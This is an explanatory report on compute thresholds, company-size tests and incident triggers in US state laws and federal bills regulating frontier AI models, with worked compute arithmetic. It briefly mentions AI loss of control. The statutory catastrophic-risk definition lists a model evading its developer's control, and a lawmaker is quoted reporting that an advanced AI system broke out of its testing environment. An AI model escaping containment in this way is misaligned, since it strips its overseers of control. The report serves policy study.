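# Compute thresholds and incident triggers in United States proposals to regulate frontier AI models, 2025 and 2026

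## What a regulatory trigger is and which laws and bills use one

A regulatory trigger is a fact that activates an obligation or a government power under a law or bill. Triggers are common in American law. The federal statute on mass layoffs applies to a company once it has 100 employees. An airline must notify federal investigators when one of its aircraft crashes, and the aviation regulator may ground a type of aircraft if it finds the design unsafe. These triggers take effect at different moments and depend on different evidence.

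Since the start of 2025, American lawmakers have written regulatory triggers for companies that build the most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such triggers. Congress has not, but members of both parties have put forward bills and drafts, most in the second half of 2026.

### Models, weights and operations

The AI models these laws address are programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, computers run the model over enormous amounts of data and repeatedly make small adjustments to the weights until the outputs improve. The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, describes a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how an input becomes an output. Anyone who copies the weights effectively has the model, so lawmakers treat theft of the weights as a serious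 event in itself.

Lawmakers usually set the compute threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. A foundation model that took more than that to train is a frontier model, and the company that trained it is a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, produces general outputs and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A program that only forecasts the weather would presumably not qualify, however much computation went into training it.

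Under the July bill, a developer deploys a model only when it lets someone outside the company use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. Access that serves mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A company could therefore use a new model internally for months without deploying it, so drafters who want to cover internal use have to mention it explicitly. Coverage can also begin before a model is finished, because the bill's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only started training one.

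### Four kinds of trigger

Four kinds of trigger recur in these laws and bills: a compute threshold, a size test, an incident and an official finding of danger. The July FRONTIER Act uses all four. Readers can use the sponsors' guide, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), to trace how the bill would apply to an imaginary company.

If the company starts a training run of more than 10^26 operations, it crosses the compute threshold and must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model. If, over the preceding 36 months, the company and its affiliates also took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, it meets a size test and acquires standing duties, which apply continuously whether or not anything has gone wrong. One is to publish a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits the gravest risks. A higher size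 test, set at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, adds a requirement for a licensed private auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization.

The theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident, the statutory term for an event that a developer must report to a new official in the Commerce Department. If the Secretary of Commerce then finds that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary may order the developer to suspend or restrict it.

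A developer can predict from its own plans and accounts whether it will meet the compute threshold or the size test, which is much of why drafters like them. Both are proxies for danger, based on the assumption that the largest models from the best-funded companies most need watching. An incident is better evidence that something is wrong, but it comes only after the problem has occurred. An official can assess the danger directly, but the resulting finding is only as good as the information the official receives.

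Much of the later argument depends on what an incident triggers. It may require the developer only to tell the government what happened, or it may trigger new restrictions, such as a pause or compulsory outside testing. Under the state laws and the July FRONTIER Act, an incident triggers only a report. For example, the July bill requires a company to report a theft of model weights, but the theft does not by itself stop the company from running the model. Restrictions apply only after the Secretary makes a finding.

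*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, drew attention to this gap. It noted that three of the bill's four types of critical safety incident require no harm, so the government would learn a good deal, but it headed the passage "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events". The complaint is fair in that the bar for restriction is high, but "events" is a little misleading. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the Secretary could act before anything had happened.

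### What the statutes mean by catastrophic risk

Most of these duties and powers refer to the term "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer will materially contribute to large-scale harm by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The harm must come from a single incident and involve either more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage and losses.

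The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve both harm above a threshold and one of the listed causes, which cover weapons, crimes and loss of control. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, lists these causes alongside the casualty figure, as though any one item were enough. A model that escapes its developer's control but could only delete some files poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense, because the harm is too small. A bridge collapse that kills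 60 people after an engineer relied on a model's bad arithmetic doesn't qualify either, because it involves none of the listed causes. The same explainer and the FRONTIER Act's official summary both give the casualty figure as 50, but the legal texts say "more than 50", which means at least 51.

The codified California text, as the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces it, excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and harm that a model caused in combination with other software, provided the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

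The July FRONTIER Act copies most of this but adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. It also replaces California's test of whether the model's help was expert-level with a test of whether the help was otherwise publicly available. Property damage under the bill excludes any fall in the value of equity, so losses from a stock market crash that an AI system set off would not count toward the $1 billion.

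The phrase "single incident" may matter more than any of these. If a model acting on its own stole $10 million from each of 200 banks over a year, the total would be $2 billion, but a developer could argue that no one theft came near the threshold. The July bill's definitions do not settle what counts as a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a later comparison, notes that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, omitted the phrase. Under that draft, the thefts could be added together more easily.

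### From the 2023 executive order to three state laws

The figure of 10^26 entered American policy through an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model above that threshold, and to share their safety test results and how they protected the model's weights. The threshold was lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Crossing either threshold triggered only a reporting requirement. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

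California's legislature had tried to impose stricter requirements at the same compute threshold with SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training began and keep the ability to shut the model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting.

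Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26. The duties that follow from the trigger changed far more than the trigger itself. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), called SB 1047 the stricter version and described SB 53 as built on published frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and reserves its heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

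A 2026 amendment brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the original act defined a large developer by computing and that the amendment substituted California's $500 million revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amended act keeps 10^26 as its compute threshold and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

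Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of California and New York, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. SB 315 adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

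None of the three states requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, defends that restraint, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Several federal proposals are based on a different judgment.

### The federal proposals

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the earliest of the main federal bills and among the more demanding. It would bar a developer from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer took part in a testing program at the Department of Energy.

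The House took a lighter approach in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text circulated for comment before a bill is introduced. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* lists the draft's main duties: safety reports before deployment, accident reports to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the AI testing body in the Commerce Department), and audits by licensed organizations. The draft would also preempt, or displace, state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

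The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, and its sponsors introduced it on July 23. In the announcement, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, noted that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a draft bill by Senate negotiators in September. According to the report, the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

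Three more texts had appeared by early December. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published the SAFE AI Act, first as an outline and then as a discussion draft, in a release that Targeted News Service carried on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act a day later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three and finds that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None of them would displace stronger state laws.

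| Proposal | Date | Sponsors | Trigger | Main consequence | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | September 29, 2025 | Sens. Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Compute above 10^26 | Federal testing program as a condition of deployment | Introduced, not enacted |
| Great American AI Act | Text of June 2, 2026, released June 4 | Reps. Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Frontier developer with revenue above $50 million; incident | Safety reports, incident reports, licensed audits | Discussion draft; source of the FRONTIER Act |
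| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 23, 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan and four others from both parties | Compute above 10^26; two size tests; incident; finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Frameworks, audits and reports; emergency orders | Introduced, not enacted |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Press report of September 14, 2026 | Senate negotiators | Official judgment that a model is unsafe | Power to block the model; also a general duty of care | Draft, not enacted |
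| Revised FRONTIER Act | Public by December 4, 2026 | Trahan | Official judgment that a model is dangerous | Power to block the model; outside evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Not enacted; Obernolte not a sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline November 19, draft text December 2, 2026 | Reps. Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) and Beyer (D) | Planned internal use or release of a frontier model; finding of serious and immediate danger | Government testing against federal standards; power to block or halt | Discussion draft |
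| MONITOR Act | December 3, 2026 | Sen. Schiff (D) | Planned release of an advanced model | Prior approval: no release without permission | Announced for introduction December 3 |

The last two rows show a trigger, the decision to deploy a model, that the state laws use only to require paperwork. In California, a developer that decides to deploy a new frontier model must publish a report. Under the MONITOR Act, it would have to obtain a license. The SAFE AI Act would go beyond release and require testing before a company uses a model internally. Its sponsors also want an emergency power. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described this power as "targeted" at models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

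The 119th Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027, and any of these bills that has not passed both chambers by then dies. Its sponsors may reintroduce the same text in the 120th Congress, but the bill gets a new number and committee referral, and hearings and votes start over. The deadline does not change the status of a discussion draft, which has not been formally introduced. LegiScan's bill-tracking page *US HB9925* (2026) showed H.R. 9925 still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

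Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January, which would put Trahan, Jacobs, Beyer and Schiff in the majority that sets the agenda and leave Obernolte, the lead sponsor of H.R. 9925, in the minority. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The administration has begun to act without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The state laws do not depend on the congressional calendar, and New York's takes effect two days before the 119th Congress ends.

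## Compute thresholds: what they measure and what they miss

### How developers count operations

An operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The state laws and the July FRONTIER Act count "integer or floating-point operations". Integers are whole numbers, and floating-point numbers are a computer's version of scientific notation. Because both kinds of operation count, a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching between them.

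The threshold is a total number of operations, not a speed, so a slow computer that runs for long enough will cross 10^26 as surely as a fast one. The two are easy to confuse because engineers use almost the same abbreviation for operations and for operations per second. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and foreign laws, confuses them in its summary.

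The usual estimate of the total is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments that software splits the training text into. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) used this estimate, and it has been standard since. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for those models the formula includes only the active parameters.

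Take a model with 1 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

That is over the usual threshold. A model with 200 billion active parameters, trained on the same data, comes out much lower:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

This model's training compute is below 10^26 operations but above 10^25, the threshold in a California bill from December 2026. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens crosses 10^26 operations at about 830 billion active parameters.

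A second method multiplies the number of chips by their working speed and the length of the run. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 30,000 chips need about 96 days to reach 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, that run costs about $140 million, and a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. The two methods should give roughly the same total, so an inspector with access to a company's computing records could use one to check the other.

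### What goes into the total

SB 53 counts compute used both in the original training run and in later changes to the model. These changes include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in a public database of AI laws. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the software adjusts the weights according to how well each attempt scored. SB 53's wording also appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill that amended New York's law, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed version of SB 315.

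The July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives changes "material modifications" to "substantial modification". The bill separately defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, which may involve no training. The drafters presumably meant further training, and they could make that clear in a few words.

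Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that later training can decide whether a law applies. Suppose a company trains a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 11 trillion tokens, which takes 6.6 × 10^25 operations. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes 5 trillion tokens of attempted answers, and the company trains it on all of them. That training takes 3 × 10^25 operations and brings the total to 9.6 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

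But generating the attempts also takes computing power. At two operations per parameter per token, it adds 10^25 operations, bringing the total to 1.06 × 10^26. The statutes include "computing for" reinforcement learning, which seems broad enough to cover generating the attempts, so this is probably a frontier model. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could still dispute that reading.

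It is less clear whether the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that another model wrote, counts toward the thresholds. The counting rules in the three state texts and the July federal bill do not mention this compute. Recital 111 of the European Union's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward the EU threshold. Under the American wording, the compute used to generate the 5 trillion tokens in the example would probably count if the model wrote them during its own reinforcement learning, but probably not if an older model had written them the month before.

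In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), New York's original RAISE Act covered any model distilled from one trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing.

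The March 2026 amendment removed that provision. CSIS suggests that legislators had realized a rule about distillation would miss small, powerful models made in other ways. A simpler explanation is that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the original on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the replacement closely follows California's text.

Without a distillation rule, the teacher's operations don't count toward the student's total, because the student is a new model with its own weights and not a modification of the teacher. If the 2.4 × 10^25 model were distilled from the 1.2 × 10^26 model in the first example, only the teacher would be a frontier model. The developer would have to publish a transparency report for the teacher but not for the student. If another company trained the student on the teacher's outputs, that company would have no obligations unless it had a frontier model of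 its own.

The computing power used to train a model can also be split between companies. Suppose Company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and Company B then fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. The resulting model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and neither company used that much. On a plain reading, the model would have no frontier developer, so nobody would have to report on it.

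Illinois and the July FRONTIER Act omit that phrase, so they are more likely to cover Company B, but they also risk covering too much. A university that made a tiny adjustment to a published frontier model might have "trained" one. California's vetoed SB 1047 addressed this with a separate test for fine-tuned models. According to AGORA's copy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the fine-tuning had to exceed its own compute threshold and cost more than $10 million.

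### How many models exceed each threshold

Very few models are publicly known to exceed 10^26. Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted only a few in October 2025, shortly after Newsom signed SB 53. CSIS reports that by May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three, from two developers: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. Epoch placed about fifteen more models between 10^25 and 10^26, so a threshold of 10^25 would have covered around eighteen.

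The real numbers are almost certainly higher, because companies now rarely publish parameter and token counts for their best models, and Epoch can list only models whose compute it can estimate. Anthropic's Mythos is not among the three, although CSIS describes it as reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The model's restricted release in April 2026 led the White House to consider having the government review the most capable models before deployment.

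If Anthropic trained Mythos with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold does not cover one of the models that most worried officials. If it used more, which seems more likely, the threshold covers Mythos, but outsiders could not tell.

Forecasters expect the number of models above the compute thresholds to grow quickly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models will be above 10^25 and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. By then many of the models above 10^26 will be well behind the best ones. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls it "scope creep" when a law that now applies mainly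 to the richest developers gradually covers others.

### The case for compute and the evidence against it

The case for a compute threshold has three premises:

- Computing power tracks capability, so the models that took the most training are the ones most able to cause great harm.
- A developer can know the figure before release, and usually before training starts.
- The threshold spares small developers, because they cannot afford to reach it.

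Heim and Koessler made an influential version of this case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), concluding that compute should serve as an initial filter to select models for closer examination but should not by itself determine which precautions a developer must take. Hooker replied in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Both papers appeared before companies began selling models that reason at length before answering. Most developments since then support Hooker on the link between compute and capability.

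Kaplan and colleagues found that a standard measure of prediction error fell by about 11% with each tenfold increase in training compute, as long as developers divided the increase sensibly between a larger model and more data. But this relationship holds only for a given way of building models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) compared two models trained with roughly the same number of operations, which a compute threshold would have treated alike. One had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The other had a quarter as many parameters and more than four times as much data, and it did better across a wide range of tests.

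*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that such improvements halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could use 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 about 27 months earlier. The estimate is rough, with a range of 5 to 14 months, but even at 14 months the threshold would stop marking the same level of performance within a few years.

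Among newer models, the one trained with more compute is also not always the better one. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 on most tests. Epoch AI argued in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI got more from additional reinforcement learning than it would have from a larger original training run. SB 53 requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so if GPT-5 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the same model released today would not need one. OpenAI would still count as a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5.

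R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, fell much further below the threshold. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for that training, roughly a thirtieth of the compute that would have made R1 a frontier model, and the later reinforcement learning added comparatively little. When R1 appeared in January 2025, it performed about as well as OpenAI's best released reasoning model on many mathematics and coding tests.

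DeepSeek also showed that distillation can pass on ability with little compute. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning an existing 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, the teacher model. The distilled model solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult mathematics contest. The same starting model reached only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of distillation. This was one subject, and a distilled model may lack its teacher's breadth, but a law that doesn't account for the teacher will underestimate the distilled model's ability.

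A developer can also make a model more capable after training by having it use more compute on each question. For the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, producing a 1,000-token answer takes about 4 × 10^14 operations. If the user instead has it make 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each and keep the best, the number of operations rises 10,000-fold. The answer may be much better, but the training compute does not change. Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a shift toward this use of compute weakens rules based on training compute.

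Defenders can reasonably reply that the companies with the most computing power for training also have the most for everything else, so compute may identify the right developers even if it misjudges some of their models. Those misjudgments still have consequences, because the July FRONTIER Act and the state laws attach most of their duties to a developer's frontier models.

The premise that developers know their compute use in advance is stronger. A developer has to reserve chips and budget for a training run, so it knows the approximate total months ahead, but it can learn what the model can do only by building and testing it. Unexpected threshold crossings will mostly come from later training. For example, a company could release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, keep improving it, and cross the threshold with an update.

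Outsiders are much less able than a developer to tell whether a model crosses a compute threshold. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to favor definitions that a company can apply early and easily and that other parties can verify. A compute threshold is easy to apply early but hard for others to verify, partly because of the law itself. The transparency report must list a model's release date and supported languages, but it need not include the number of training operations. A company that decides it is just below the threshold does not have to show anyone its calculation.

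Almost no small developers can afford a training run of about $140 million. California's Legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. The Legislature therefore spared these companies because of the burden, without assuming that they would always be safe.

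The protection that a compute threshold gives small companies also weakens as computing gets cheaper. If the price of an operation fell by three-quarters, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $35 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. Revenue and spending tests can exempt such a company from the heavier duties, but they can also exempt a small company whose model is dangerous.

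The three state laws may also miss specialized models. A biology model trained with 10^24 operations is far below the threshold, and it may not count as a foundation model anyway. The laws have no equivalent of the 2023 executive order's lower threshold for biological models.

### Who may change the number

Regular updating is the usual answer to a threshold that goes out of date. Lawmakers have arranged it in quite different ways.

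| Law or bill | Threshold | Who may change it | Direction | First review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Department of Technology recommends; Legislature decides | Up or down | By January 1, 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Office in the Department of Financial Services may recommend; Legislature decides | Up or down | From January 1, 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315, engrossed text | 10^26 | Emergency management agency may recommend; General Assembly decides | Up or down | By January 1, 2029 |
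| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | 10^26 | Director of CAISI recommends | Up or down | By January 1, 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security decides by regulation | Up only | At least every two years |

The entry for the June draft relies on the comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, which reports that CAISI's director would make annual recommendations about the key definitions.

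California considered letting the attorney general adjust the definition, but amendments in September 2025 removed that power and dropped coverage of models below the compute threshold (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Only an annual report to the Legislature remains. This keeps the decision with elected representatives, but a new threshold could take a year or more to become law after the department recommends it.

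The July FRONTIER Act would be faster, since the Under Secretary could change the threshold by regulation with at least 180 days' notice. But the bill allows only an increase, as the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms. It also requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best captures models presenting catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". These requirements conflict because better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold, and the Under Secretary could not lower it.

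Critics of the provision want it reversed so that the threshold could come down. The arithmetic supports them. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls eightfold in the two years between reviews, so a model that would have needed 10^26 operations at one review would need about 1.25 × 10^25 at the next.

One argument for allowing the official only to raise the threshold is that the official can then relieve companies of duties but cannot impose them on companies that Congress chose to leave out. The forecasts of 200 or more covered models by 2030 also suggest that Congress will want a way to exempt older designs. However, the bill already constrains the official with a list of criteria and a rulemaking procedure, which could apply to lowering the threshold as well as raising it.

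The June 2026 executive order on voluntary federal testing took a third approach and set no compute threshold. Crowell & Moring notes that the order leaves the director of the National Security Agency to set the compute level for covered models. The director can respond quickly to new evidence, but developers cannot tell from the order whether it covers them. This uncertainty matters less in a voluntary program than it would in a law with penalties.

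California may soon lower its threshold by statute. AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7, 2026, would amend SB 53. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of the bill, puts the new threshold at 10^25. The sponsor's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026), gives no figure, but *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) also reports that the bill would cover more companies.

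By Epoch's May count, the lower threshold would cover about eighteen known models instead of three. It would also match the level at which the EU imposes its strictest duties on general-purpose models. R1 would still fall below it, with about a third of the required compute. Mowshowitz supports AB 1 and a companion bill, SB 27, which would cap the share of computing power companies may use for AI research.

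A moving threshold could reduce the need for these revisions. Kumar and Manning examined a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold would keep rising. But a developer's status would depend on the size of its largest competitor's training run, and competitors keep those figures secret. The threshold would also tend to rise over time, so it would address scope creep but not the problem of small, capable models.

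### Filters and capability tests

Heim and Koessler described compute as a first filter, which answers some of the objections. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, a later test can clear it, and under SB 53 the developer loses little more than the time spent writing a report. The developer would lose much more under a law that made it wait for permission to release the model.

A compute threshold used as a first filter misses dangerous models that fall below it. Later tests cannot catch them, because the law requires testing only from developers the filter has selected. A legislature that defends the threshold as a first filter should therefore set it low and accept some unnecessary paperwork, but the American laws set it high, at 10^26 operations.

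One remedy is to let officials add individual models that fall below a compute threshold. CSIS explains that the EU's AI Office can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, which places it under the strictest duties. CSIS suggests that Michigan consider a similar power in H.B. 4668, a bill that sets its threshold by computing cost instead of number of operations. Designation would cover a model like R1, but only after someone had noticed what it could do.

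A more direct remedy is a capability threshold, which applies when a model can do something dangerous, such as guide an amateur through making a pathogen. It measures what lawmakers care about and treats a distilled or unusually efficient model the same as any other. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe the capability thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, but each company chooses its own, and the duty applies only to companies that meet both the compute threshold and a revenue test.

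The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, would have defined covered companies by capability as well as scale. It lists training above 10^26 operations as one of several measures of scale and lets a new commission adjust that number. To be covered, a company would also have to control AI systems that exceed a capability threshold set by the commission, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

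That combination would exempt large but harmless models. It would be less effective at covering small, dangerous ones, because their developers might never meet any of the measures of scale. Capability tests also have practical weaknesses. Developers cannot run them until a model is at least partly trained, and a poor test may miss an ability that a determined user would find. Evaluators may disagree about how much help with a weapon is too much.

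If a law covers only developers whose models have shown a dangerous capability, a developer can avoid coverage by not testing for one. The law therefore has to determine who must test based on something known before the results are. Compute can serve this purpose even if it predicts danger poorly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, reached a similar view, finding compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures for the time being, and best in combination with others.

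AB 1 comes closer to this arrangement than SB 53 does. According to its sponsor, the bill would require developers to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. With the threshold at 10^25, developers would have to test many models that state law does not currently require them to examine.

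## How company size decides which standing duties apply

The compute threshold selects developers by the size of a model. Most of the laws and bills then require only the larger companies among them to publish a safety framework, register with the government or hire an auditor. The three state laws measure company size by revenue. The July FRONTIER Act also counts spending on AI, so it can cover companies that have raised a great deal of money but sell nothing.

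### Why lawmakers add a size test

Few small companies can afford to cross the compute threshold today, but if computing became cheaper, a size test would exempt them from the heavier duties. A size test also lets lawmakers match the cost of a duty to what the developer can afford. A company can write a short report at each release with its existing staff, but a yearly outside audit could be a burden for a startup.

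Supporters mostly talk about startups. In The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for the June draft, contrasts the draft with AB 2013, a California law with no size test. AB 2013 requires startups and open-source developers, as well as the largest companies, to post summaries of their training data.

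### Revenue, spending and the word "and"

The $500 million test in SB 53 counts gross revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. New York now uses the same test, and the Future of Privacy Forum says Illinois's SB 315 has much the same definition.

New York's original act combined the compute threshold with a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. At $140 million for each 10^26 operations, a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations costs about $420 million. The original act would have covered that model's developer even if it had no revenue.

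The June draft, U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), used revenue twice. A company needed more than $50 million in the previous calendar year to count as a frontier developer at all, and more than $500 million to count as a large one. The July bill replaced this with three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. There is no size test.
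- A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months.
- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period.

Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. The U.S. House bill joins its two figures with "both" and "and", so a developer has to meet each one.

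The spending figure is 20 times the revenue figure, so the revenue figure will rarely affect which duties apply. In the middle tier, it excludes only developers that have spent $1 billion on AI but have revenue of $50 million or less. It is hard to see why those companies in particular should have lighter duties.

### Three invented developers

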